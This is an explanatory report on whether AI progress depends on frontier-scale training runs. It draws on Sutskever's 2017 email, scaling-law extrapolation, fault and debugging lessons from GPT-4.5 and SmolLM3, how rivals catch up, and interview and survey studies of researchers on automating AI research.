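Some researchers favored big experiments before today's language models existed. On 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote in an email to his colleague Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and one other person that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly", and that running many experiments was much less useful. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during its legal fight with Musk.

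Sutskever explained that a large cluster used to let a company run more experiments at once but could not make a single large experiment run faster, so a university lab could compete with Google. Engineers had recently learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors in a single experiment. They could now run an experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle in about the same time. The smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had therefore become 10 to 100 times larger.

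His example was OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. Each experiment used more than a thousand processor cores, even though the team used extremely small networks and only the one-against-one version of the game. He wrote that to win the full five-against-five game, OpenAI would have to run fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger.

The 95% figure is Sutskever's judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. He was also arguing for funding. In the same email he said OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months, and Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute being a constraint.

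Many of the experiments Sutskever called big at the time would also be small by today's standards. In July 2017 he put OpenAI's whole cluster at 600 GPUs, which would equal about 19 current GPUs by the estimate he later gave Patel.

He was comparing one large experiment with many parallel ones, and he argued that some results don't appear at all until an experiment is large enough. That supports running large experiments, but it has little bearing on crossing curves. He also didn't discuss whether small results mislead.

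In other emails, Sutskever gave more weight to people and ideas. In February 2016 he told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that massive clusters "play a less important role". In July 2017, a month after the 95% email, he wrote that OpenAI was short of smart people to try out ideas, and that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers struggle to keep track of longer experiments. In 2025 he told Patel that compute was no longer the obvious obstacle. He seems to have emphasized whichever input was scarcer at the time, so the 95% figure describes OpenAI in mid-2017 better than it describes AI research in general.

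### Whether medium runs can catch the failures

Defenders of small experiments can fairly reply to the crossing example that nobody would choose a recipe from the hour-long test alone. By the medium run, X's lead has shrunk from 6.0% to 2.1%, and Y has nearly caught up with the old recipe. A researcher who extends both trends will correctly predict that X harms the frontier model and Y helps it. Each prediction uses less than a thousandth of the frontier run's compute.

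That works perfectly only because the example has no noise. Reflection's 5% threshold for noise corresponds to about half a percent of the error above the floor in this example. If both measurements could be wrong by that much, the forecast for the frontier run could be wrong by about 1.5 percentage points. X would still look harmful and Y helpful. But a change that saved 5% of the compute at frontier size would be too small to distinguish from noise, and modern recipes consist largely of such changes.

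Researchers can narrow the uncertainty by testing more sizes, repeating runs and improving their measurements. Joseph stressed better measurement, according to Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*. He wants evaluations that measure something relevant, run quickly and have little noise, so that his team can base decisions on them.

The successes of scaling laws are also less helpful here than they first appear, because they show how well people can predict the error of a *given* recipe. According to Y Combinator, the relation between compute and performance has held over more than 11 orders of magnitude. Reflection's Beam finished where its team had forecast. In the talk quoted in *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI researcher named predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT models. But to choose between two recipes, people have to predict the difference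 between two errors. With an exponent of 0.1, a forecast within 1% of the true error above the floor would be excellent, but that 1% is equivalent to about 10% of the compute, which is more than most single changes save.

Some decisions also lack a reliable curve to extend. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the relation is clear only between a model's parameter count, the amount of training data from a fixed distribution, and the error on held-out text of the same kind. Companies have since tried to scale other things, including the quality of the data and the length of a model's reasoning. The scaling law is not known to hold when a team changes its mixture of data. A curve fitted to smaller runs also cannot predict a problem whose cause is absent from all of them, which may be why some of the lines that Douglas saw tailed off.

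A test doesn't always have to be at the largest scale to settle a question, however. In the 2026 panel, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leads, recalled the early work on distillation. Geoffrey Hinton had explored the idea on his laptop with MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. Vinyals felt they had to show it working at scale, The Transcript Desk reports. They trained 50 models on 300 million images, a very large number at the time, and distilled them into one. That model was much more accurate than any single model they could have trained on the raw data, which showed that the idea was useful.

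Medium runs and careful extrapolation should therefore catch the worst reversals. Close decisions, and problems that appear only at larger sizes, still need near-frontier experiments, and a company can run only a few of those. In the crossing example, the de-risking run is the first in which X does worse than the old recipe. Comparing two recipes at that size takes 18% of the frontier run's compute, so five comparisons would take almost as much as the frontier run.

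A company can get part of this evidence from models it has already trained. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's convention was that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute. The previous flagship would then have used a hundredth of the next one's compute, and could serve as an upper rung on the company's ladder. Each big run therefore also gives the company a better starting point for its next forecast, which is another reason to follow Douglas's advice and keep doing them.

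### Decisions that wait for a large run

Douglas, Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals would leave the following decisions to a large run, though a near-frontier one may be enough for several of them:

- whether a change that helped small and medium models goes into the final recipe (Douglas and Dean)
- which promising changes to combine, and which to drop when the combination disappoints (Shazeer and Dean)
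- how far to reduce numerical precision before it harms the model (Shazeer)
- whether to rely on a method that has worked only on a toy problem (Vinyals, on distillation)
- whether to keep building on a line of research whose efficiency gains all come from smaller models (Douglas)

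## What is learned only by running frontier training

Some people who carry out frontier runs believe the work taught them things they couldn't have learned from small experiments or published papers. This claim is separate from the one about choosing a recipe, because a team could pick the best possible recipe and still struggle to train the model if a chip miscalculates, a program reads the wrong part of memory, or nobody can tell whether a bump in the error curve matters. In their view, people learn to handle such problems mainly by running into them, and much of what they learn stays tacit.

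The fullest public account from a leading company is OpenAI's April 2025 talk about GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, interviewed three people who built the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who worked on data efficiency and algorithms.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-4.5

OpenAI began the project about two years before the release, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the talk. The company knew that a large new cluster was coming and wanted a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. The work took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 now, and Paino guessed five to ten people. While working on GPT-4.5, OpenAI had already used the new methods to train a model of about GPT-4's ability with far fewer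 people than the original needed.

GPT-4 was still the same size, but OpenAI's staff had gained experience and built better software. Only the experience is tacit knowledge, and an engineer who leaves for a rival takes it along but leaves the software behind. Selsam offered another explanation. He said that anything new becomes far easier once people know somebody else has done it, because the hard part is having the conviction to try. If he is right, rivals get some of the benefit without hiring anyone or seeing any code.

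*Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a large rehearsal that OpenAI held six to nine months before the training run to test whether the model's design and the computing system worked well together at scale. The team still started the real run with many unresolved problems, as it almost always does, because fixing everything first would have delayed the run too long.

One problem was that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to spread the training over several clusters and change how the system managed the model's state, meaning the parameters and other numbers needed to continue training. Early on, training was so slow that the estimated time to finish was about two years. The engineers kept fixing problems while the model trained, and the estimate came down.

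Google had already dealt with part of this. Dean told Patel that Gemini 1.5 had trained across several metropolitan areas, and that Google had said so in its public report on the model. Each training step of a large model takes at least a few seconds, so a 50-millisecond delay between sites hardly matters if the connection can carry all the parameter updates in time. OpenAI could therefore have known from that report that the method worked, but its engineers still had to make it work with their own chips, network and software.

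New hardware causes problems that no earlier run could have revealed. Tootoonchian said that a new generation of chips fails often at first, then much less once engineers understand the causes. A company that plans around the later failure rate will underestimate how often the chips fail in the first weeks.

### Why short runs miss rare faults

If a fault has probability p of occurring at any one step of training (one update of the parameters), the chance of seeing it at least once in n steps is:

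1 − (1 − p)^n

One of the crashes during GPT-4.5's training occurred between once every hundred and once every thousand steps. At one in a thousand, a 50-step test has about a 5% chance of triggering the crash. A 1,000-step test has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once but only a 26% chance of triggering it at least twice, and engineers can easily dismiss a single crash as bad luck. A run of 100,000 steps would crash about a hundred times.

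Hardware faults depend more on the number of chips and how long they run. Hamamoto notes that a cluster with ten times as many GPUs has ten times as many failures, even if each GPU is just as reliable. Tootoonchian said OpenAI also sees kinds of failure that the manufacturers have never seen. The table shows the chance that each run on the example ladder has each of two faults at least once. One fault occurs on average once per 100,000 GPU-hours, and the other once per 10 million.

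| Rung | GPU-hours | Fault once per 100,000 GPU-hours | Fault once per 10 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long test | 75 | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| Medium run | 67,000 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Combined test | 740,000 | 99.9% | 7% |
| De-risking run | 6.7 million | nearly 100% | 49% |
| Frontier run | 74 million | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

On 30,000 chips, the frontier run would last a little over 100 days. The more common fault would occur about 740 times, or roughly once every three hours. The chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all. If each stop sets the run back half an hour, the run loses about 15 days. The medium run would have only a 50% chance of hitting this fault even once. The rarer fault would occur about seven times in the frontier run, and even the de-risking run would have a 50% chance of missing it.

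A fault can also affect only one machine. If one machine in a thousand makes arithmetic errors without reporting them, an hour-long test on ten machines has about a 1% chance of including one. A frontier run on 3,750 machines with eight chips each would include three or four on average.

These figures assume that faults occur independently and at a steady rate, which real ones often don't. They are also not especially pessimistic. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of its training run for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model. Over about two months on 992 GPUs, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines, or roughly one machine per 14,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the example frontier run would need more than 5,000 replacements.

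*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in the servers that search users' data for ChatGPT. The same arithmetic applies to training, although these servers weren't used for it. The cause was an 18-year-old bug in libunwind, a widely used software library. Whenever the program recovered from an error in a certain way, it was vulnerable for about a tenth of a billionth of a second, and it crashed if a timing signal arrived in that window. The signals came about every hundredth of a second, so each recovery had about a one in 100 million chance of causing a crash.

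An overloaded server could perform 10,000 such recoveries a second, so it would crash about once every three hours. A server performing one a second would run for about three years between crashes. OpenAI saw more than a dozen crashes a day across all its servers. Bronson and his colleagues had at first thought the window was far too short to explain the crashes.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

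During the GPT-4.5 training run, engineers were investigating several problems with different symptoms. They voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. It was a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library that many AI researchers use.

The team suspected its own new, complicated code before a basic PyTorch function that everybody uses. OpenAI had written most of the low-level code for the run and used PyTorch's functions only in a few cases where speed mattered little. According to Hamamoto, the function read the wrong memory only with certain data and only on certain code paths. An engineer reading through the code noticed that OpenAI's run took a path that most users probably never take. Deciphr AI reports that all the outstanding bugs disappeared after the fix, although their symptoms had seemed unrelated.

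A team can live with a crash this rare, because it can restart from the last saved copy of the model. Tootoonchian thought discipline meant continuing to look for the cause. If the team had given up, several other problems would have remained, and it would not have known that they shared a cause.

Bronson's team had the opposite problem, two bugs that it mistook for one. Besides the fault in libunwind, a single machine was doing arithmetic incorrectly. The engineers had ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes caused by libunwind came from several regions and several types of machine. They had also ruled out the part of the program containing the libunwind bug, because the crashes caused by the faulty machine happened elsewhere in the program.

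They made progress when they stopped studying individual crashes and had ChatGPT write a script to classify every crash from the previous year. One group of crashes came from a single region and began on a clear date, which led them to the bad machine. Several weeks of stress tests on that machine did not reproduce the error. The remaining crashes all happened during error recovery.

The two cases support the claim that some problems can be found only in large systems, because engineers need to see many occurrences before they can spot a pattern. Once someone has found such a problem, however, it is easy to share what they learned. OpenAI sent libunwind's maintainers a fix and a small program that triggers the bug, so anyone can now confirm it on one computer. The next company to train a model the size of GPT-4.5 won't have to rediscover the torch.sum bug either, as long as it uses a corrected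 version of PyTorch.

### Errors that never cause a crash

Engineers notice a crash, but Shazeer worries that a fault may only make the model slightly worse, so nobody has reason to investigate. Dean told Patel that neural networks tolerate noise so well that they learn to work around many setup mistakes. His half-joking example was one bad machine that corrupts the same digit in every update it sends.

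Shazeer said most bugs do nothing, some make the model worse, and some make it better. When a bug helps, researchers learn something new by accident, because they never had the budget to try it at scale. This is unusual evidence for the value of large runs, because it concerns ideas that nobody would have chosen to test.

A small loss of quality wastes a lot of compute in a frontier run. In the example, a silent fault that raised the error above the floor by half a percent would waste about 3.6 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as all of Beam's pretraining used. Even an excellent forecast would not reveal the fault.

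Researchers also need a reliable way to measure the model. If their test text resembles the training data, a change that makes the model memorise more will seem to make it smarter. OpenAI's team said its best test was the company's internal code, which the team knows is not on the public internet.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a clear example of a silent fault. After SmolLM3 had trained on about a trillion of its 11 trillion tokens, its error was falling as expected. But the 3-billion-parameter model scored worse on benchmarks than the team's previous 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same stage.

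The cause was an error in how the team had split the model across GPUs. SmolLM3 was large enough that the team had to divide each layer's parameters between them. Every parameter should start with its own random value, but each GPU had generated the same sequence of random numbers, so the pieces of a layer started as copies of each other. The earlier model fit on one GPU and never had the problem. The team fixed the error and restarted training from scratch. It estimated that the restart and debugging used about 46,000 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the main run took.

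Two problems slowed the same run. Shared storage could not keep the training data available, and the data loader slowed down when the planned run was long, so its slowdown had not appeared in short tests.

SmolLM3 is tiny by the standards of a frontier company, so these lessons did not need frontier compute. The small experiments missed the random-number error because they left out a part of the software that the main run used. A short test could have caught it if the team had split a small model across chips in the same way as the large one. In such cases a team can learn most of what it needs by running a small model on the full system, though someone has to think of the test. The rare hardware faults in the table, however, will show up only with more GPU-hours.

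### Deciding when to step in

The GPT-4.5 team watched many measurements during the run and often could not tell what they meant. One speaker compared the work to "reading tea leaves". When Altman asked how often something looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, a speaker said probably about half the time, and added that if it were less, the team would not be looking closely enough.

A team that investigates more weak signals will have more false alarms and miss fewer real faults, so that proportion doesn't mean the engineers recognised trouble no better than chance. Deciding how to respond to each alarm is difficult. Stopping the example frontier run for a day would leave 30,000 chips idle and lose 720,000 GPU-hours, about as much as the whole combined test used. If half the alarms are false and the team stops for a day each time, it loses two days for each real problem. If it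 carries on instead, it may spend weeks training a damaged model.

Meta's engineers had to make such decisions repeatedly with OPT-175B. When the model's error shot up, they went back to a saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. They noticed that the error tended to shoot up when the values in the model's last layer also grew sharply, and they used this to choose which saved copy to restart from. They worked this out partly by trial and error during the run. Researchers have since reproduced some kinds of instability in controlled experiments on small models, so newer teams can practise on some of the same problems with much less compute.

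Changing a healthy run partway through can also improve it. Deciphr AI reports that some changes made during GPT-4.5's training helped more than the team had expected. But OpenAI trained only one model of that size, so it had no run without those changes for comparison.

### What people have written down

The know-how in these accounts covers running the infrastructure, diagnosing faults, judging when to intervene, and sensing which ideas will scale. Companies and researchers have published something about each, but much more about some than others.

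Infrastructure is the best-documented part of what teams learn only by running frontier training. Hugging Face explains how it fixed its storage and data loading, and advises other teams on how to prepare. But this advice goes out of date because each new generation has different chips, larger networks and new software. Tootoonchian said GPT-4.5 was about as much as OpenAI's computing system could handle. To scale up another tenfold, he wanted the training method and the computing system designed together to tolerate failures, so that staff would not have to keep the run going by hand.

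Methods of diagnosis stay useful for longer. Bronson's advice to collect data on every crash before theorising about any one would apply to most large computer systems. His team also used its experience to make the program record more information when it crashes, so engineers can recognise the same hardware fault from the logs alone.

The record on when to intervene in a training run consists mostly of individual cases. A reader of Meta's logbook can see what the engineers knew, what they did and what happened next. Such cases are useful, as case reports are to doctors, but a new team can't tell from them whether a bump in its own training curves is harmless.

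Companies have tried to use explicit procedures instead of intuition to judge which ideas will scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the process behind a model with 35 billion active parameters, including a framework for basing pretraining decisions on how results scale. Reflection has published the rules of its ladder, including the 5% threshold for noise. OpenAI keeps revising its scaling-law methods to guide later models.

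The procedures do not remove the need for judgement. Even after a year of preparation, GPT-4.5's developers were surprised by how differently parts of their work scaled. They did not say in the talk which parts scaled well and which scaled badly. A company has reason to keep this private, since a list of promising ideas that failed at scale would save its rivals a lot of compute. Some of what outsiders take for tacit knowledge may therefore be information that companies could write down but keep secret. Such information can spread quickly if it leaks, whereas a skill takes time to learn even when nobody is hiding it.

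### How quickly rivals catch up

Several rivals have quickly matched or nearly matched a breakthrough, which would be unlikely if frontier know-how were both essential and slow to acquire. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

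In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said something similar about reasoning. He said OpenAI had worked on it for years, and it then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months.

Epoch AI points out that even a company that knew at once how to copy a new model would need about three months to train its own. A rival that releases a similar model six months later has therefore had only about three months to work out the method, unless it had already started on the same idea.

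But these examples are better evidence about copying an idea than about running the largest training jobs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its reasoning model R1, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. DeepSeek's total is less than the de-risking run on the example ladder would use. DeepSeek matched much of what o1 did with perhaps a tenth of the compute, but it did not have to keep a run of GPT-4.5's size going. Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had also trained large models before, so they already had their own tacit knowledge.

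A better test would be a new company with plenty of chips and no history of large runs. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, comes fairly close, though it hired people who had worked at other leading companies. It released Grok 3, a very large model, within two years, so a lack of shared history did not prevent it from training at frontier scale. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. That would fit a milder version of the claim, in which inexperience wastes compute but doesn't stop a company from training a large model.

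Hiring is one of the main explanations for fast followers, and it is compatible with tacit knowledge being important. If engineers carry the know-how, a rival can get it by hiring them. Leading companies may gain more know-how than they lose this way, since they tend to pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living.

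Published work is more direct evidence against the claim, because a company that can learn a method from a paper doesn't need the people who invented it. Even an announcement without details can help. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, saying that once one runner had done it, others knew it was possible and put in the effort. Selsam had made the same point about his own field.

Followers can also distil a leading company's model without learning how to build one. Epoch AI cites versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 that were trained on R1's outputs. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8% on GPQA.

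About 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. A follower's good benchmark scores may therefore be weak evidence that its staff could have trained the original model. But companies that use distillation probably still have to build their own reinforcement learning environments and do that training themselves.

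The gap that remains between leaders and followers is also poor evidence for tacit knowledge, because the leaders have much more compute. A follower with all of a leader's know-how could still be behind for lack of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference, and notes that both Chinese companies still spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

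If know-how becomes less scarce as the frontier moves, that would help explain why followers catch up quickly even though GPT-4.5 was hard to train. OpenAI needed hundreds of people for that model, its largest, but thought five to ten could by then repeat the previous one, because it had already fixed the bugs, written the software and learned that the approach worked. A rival working at a tenth of the leader's scale can get some of the same benefit from published fixes, experienced recruits and knowing that the result is possible. The company making the next tenfold jump has to deal with new machines and new faults without any written guidance.

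## What interviews and surveys of researchers found

Most of the evidence for the three views comes from people giving their own opinions in podcasts and company talks. Several research groups have instead asked a number of researchers the same questions and reported the answers without naming them. Only one, Forethought, asked directly how much a company would gain by running its experiments at a smaller scale.

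### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, conducted in March 2024. The interviewers asked each one to imagine a company that replaced every employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the original but able to think 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing only at the recent rate, though it would get extra compute to run the copies.

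The interviewees estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how soon the copies could deliver several years of normal progress. Most expected the main constraint to be how long experiments take to run. One said that a lack of compute was already holding research back, with a backlog of experiments waiting to run.

The interviewer then went through possible ways around the shortage. The copies might eliminate bugs, design experiments better, or share chips and staff more sensibly between teams. They might also work out which experiments could run at a smaller scale, then extrapolate the results. The table gives each researcher's estimate of the speed-up from each change. The last column converts their forecasts of overall progress into multiples of the normal pace.

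| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments where possible | Better sharing of chips and staff | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing all bugs | about the same as fixing bugs | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times | 20 times |
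| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" | little | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 5% | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% | 5% | 5 to 10 times |

The overall forecasts from Researchers 1, 4 and 5 each cover ten years of normal progress, while Researcher 2's covers five years and Researcher 3's covers sixty. The figures for smaller experiments describe only the time saved on the experimental part of a project. If that part takes 100 days now, it would take 95 by Researcher 1's estimate, 83 to 87 by Researcher 5's, and 10 by Researcher 3's.

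### Why the answers differ so much

These estimates imply very different beliefs about how much compute companies waste. Suppose the copies could shrink some experiments to almost nothing and still get the right answer, and those experiments take up a share f of all experiment time. Without that time, the experimental work would go 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. A 5% speed-up then means f is about 5%, a speed-up of 15% to 20% means f is 13% to 17%, and a tenfold speed-up means f is 90%. On this reading, Researcher 1 thought companies already run nearly all experiments as small as they safely can, and Researcher 3 thought they hardly ever do.

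It is reasonable to believe either that companies would gain a lot from running smaller experiments or that they would gain little. Interviewees pointed out that small experiments are already standard practice, which leaves less to gain. But Noam Shazeer has complained that everyone wants to run experiments at the largest possible scale. If that habit is common, a company could save a lot by running smaller experiments.

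The interviewees may also have been answering different questions. One replied to the suggestion about smaller experiments by saying that the AI would have better information and intuitions for deciding "what to try at large scale". An interviewee who counts the gain from choosing large experiments better will give a higher figure than one who thinks only about shrinking the experiments already planned.

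Some of the spread also reflects that some researchers gave higher estimates than others across all four changes. Researchers 1 and 5 gave small figures for every change, while Researcher 3 gave larger ones. Comparing the four estimates within each researcher's answers is therefore more informative. Four of the five appear to have expected more from smaller experiments than from eliminating bugs or improving design, and only Researcher 1 put smaller experiments last. This is suggestive, but the sample is very small. If researchers in general were evenly split on whether smaller experiments would help more than fixing bugs, a random sample of five would still include four or more who thought so about 19% of the time.

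The separate gains don't combine into a consistent forecast either. Researcher 5's four gains multiply to only about 1.5 even at the top of each range, so most of that researcher's fivefold to tenfold acceleration would have to come from elsewhere. Researcher 3's lowest figures for bugs, design and smaller experiments multiply to 40, but their conservative estimate for a whole project was 8 to 11 times. The interviewees gave rough impressions of each change and stressed their uncertainty.

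Forethought concluded that abundant labour would help small experiments more than large ones, because a small experiment mostly takes up the time of whoever codes it. That seems right for the first increases in labour, but compute would become scarce again long before labour grew 900-fold. If 200 researchers each ran one of the example ladder's hour-long tests every working day, at 75 GPU-hours per test, they would use 75,000 GPU-hours a week. If 900 times as much labour produced 900 times as many tests, the company would need 67.5 million GPU-hours a week, almost as much as its entire frontier run, and would have to ration even its smallest tests.

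Interviewees also thought that large experiments lose little time to bugs, because researchers usually run them at small scale first. But Hugging Face had to restart training SmolLM3 because of a bug in a part of the software that its smaller model hadn't used.

### Methods that fail when small

One interviewee warned that small experiments are of limited use when their results don't carry over to larger models, and that some techniques work only at larger scales. The interviewee gave the example of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks compete. For example, one network produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Each learns from the other's successes, so training can break down if either gets too far ahead. Forethought does not say how large a GAN has to be before it works.

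The other example was *reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)*, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. RLHF works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A likely reason is that it mainly strengthens abilities the model already has. If 40% of a model's answers are good, 64% of randomly chosen pairs contain at least one good answer, compared with about 0.2% of pairs if only one answer in a thousand is good. People can still choose the less bad of two poor answers, but this teaches the model much less about what a good answer looks like.

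Methods that do nothing below a certain size are harder to spot than methods whose advantage grows steadily with scale, because runs below that size show no trend to extend. Change Y in the crossing example started out worse than the old recipe, but a researcher could see it catching up in the small and medium runs.

An interviewee suggested that researchers could partly avoid this by choosing the smallest scale that still gives them most of the information. That is easy for RLHF now that people know roughly how capable a model has to be. Nobody knows this for a new method, so a researcher whose small test fails has to guess whether the idea is bad, the model is too weak, or the setup is at fault. Ryan Greenblatt believes the setup was often at fault in early attempts to train models to reason.

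RLHF is also an example of fine-tuning a large model with little compute, which Greenblatt counts as a small experiment. One interviewee thought that lack of talent limited fine-tuning more than lack of compute did. RLHF is evidence against doing all research on models the size of GPT-2, but it doesn't show that each new idea needs its own frontier run.

### How researchers described their daily work

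For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI. He spent an hour with each, asking what their daily work involved, which tasks AI might take over, and how to test whether it could. Several people brought up scale, though he didn't ask how large experiments need to be.

Explaining why AI systems struggle with novel work, Participant 6 said that these systems have mostly done things people had done before, whereas frontier researchers have to get things running at extremely large scales and invent new training methods. The participant said these methods "haven't ever worked on small models, but now work." This is the most direct statement in any of the interview studies that some methods have no small-scale version. But Participant 6 didn't name a method, so nobody can check whether it fails on small models or whether people just hadn't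 made it work there.

Participant 7 suggested testing AI systems on "figuring out scaling laws for a particular application." Owen listed this as an example of using small experiments to predict large-scale behaviour, and classed it as harder to automate. A computer can easily fit a curve to finished runs, but it is harder to decide which runs to do, what to measure, and whether the curve can be trusted beyond the largest run.

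Researchers also use small experiments to explain what they have seen in large models. Participant 8 described noticing something odd in a big model, then trying to reproduce it in a very simple example. Someone who works this way could truthfully say that nearly all their experiments are small, even though they needed the large model to find something to investigate.

Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those directly involved in large experiments found running them a significant challenge. Participant 4 kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs and when each should run, and Participant 5 had to make sure that cluster faults didn't cause jobs to fail partway through. Participant 5 also said that much of this work would never appear in a typical research paper, which fits the claim that some frontier know-how stays tacit.

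Only four of the eight researchers had helped develop large language models at frontier companies or for leading open-source projects, and one of those four worked mainly on evaluating finished models. The other four could describe research in their own areas well but had little basis for judging what a frontier training run requires.

Many participants spent a great deal of time writing and fixing code. Participant 4 had spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention, which uses less compute than standard attention by skipping some earlier tokens, and thought that an AI system able to do such work would automate 60% of the job. Participant 3 estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time. These accounts support Forethought's conclusion that labour limits small experiments more than compute does.

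Three participants did raise compute as an obstacle to automation, but they meant the compute needed to run the AI systems that would do the research. If those systems needed a lot of compute, a company might prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and larger models.

### Compute as one obstacle among several

A larger set of interviews followed a year later, in August and September 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. (Douglas is Raymond Douglas, not Sholto Douglas.) Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had done so previously. Nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits.

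The interviewers asked what might stand in the way of AI systems that automate AI research. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some participants saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. The interviewers didn't ask all 25 participants whether compute limits research, so the 14 who didn't mention it may still think it does.

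Participant 1, a frontier researcher in the study, called human time "a very key constraint on progress" and expected that constraint to disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough. Forethought's interviewees mostly named compute instead, but they had been told to imagine that labour was abundant. Both answers can be right, because a company can be short of researchers today and become short of chips once AI systems do the researchers' work.

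Field and colleagues did not ask about the size of experiments. The most relevant remark came from Participant 17, a doctoral student, who said that to make a real contribution, an AI researcher would have to propose a new approach to *post-training*, the stages of training after pretraining, and verify that it works at a scale of 30 billion, presumably parameters. That is ten times the size of SmolLM3 and as large as the de-risking run on the example ladder. But the test would use far less compute than that run because a researcher can start from an existing model.

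In July 2025, experts from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society discussed many of the same issues at a day-and-a-half workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists compute as one of three possible bottlenecks, alongside tasks that are hard to automate and a shortage of data on real-world work. It covers compute in a single sentence and doesn't discuss how large an experiment has to be.

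Participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence that favoured the other side, which helps explain why such disagreements last. The same could easily happen in disagreements about what small experiments can show. If a small-scale result failed on a larger model, someone confident in small experiments could blame poor experimental design, which better researchers would fix. If the result held, a sceptic could call it an easy case.

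In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, published a pilot forecasting study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have very good records in general forecasting contests. They predicted how fast *effective compute* would grow, which combines growth in physical compute with improvements in methods. If a company doubles its compute and also learns to get the same performance from half as much, its effective compute has grown fourfold.

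The forecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that post-training improvements were the most likely to speed up. This agrees with the interviewee who told Forethought that fine-tuning is short of talent rather than chips.

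METR also asked what would happen if AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median probabilities of a threefold acceleration became 20.5% and 18%, so most forecasters still thought it unlikely. A shortage of compute for experiments could be one reason, but they may have had others, such as a belief that ideas get harder to find. Five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, and METR warns that they don't represent the field.

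### What limits researchers across the field

CSET ran the largest survey of AI researchers on compute in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Its report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, found that access to compute was not the main constraint for most of the US researchers surveyed. The academic version, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), analysed 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

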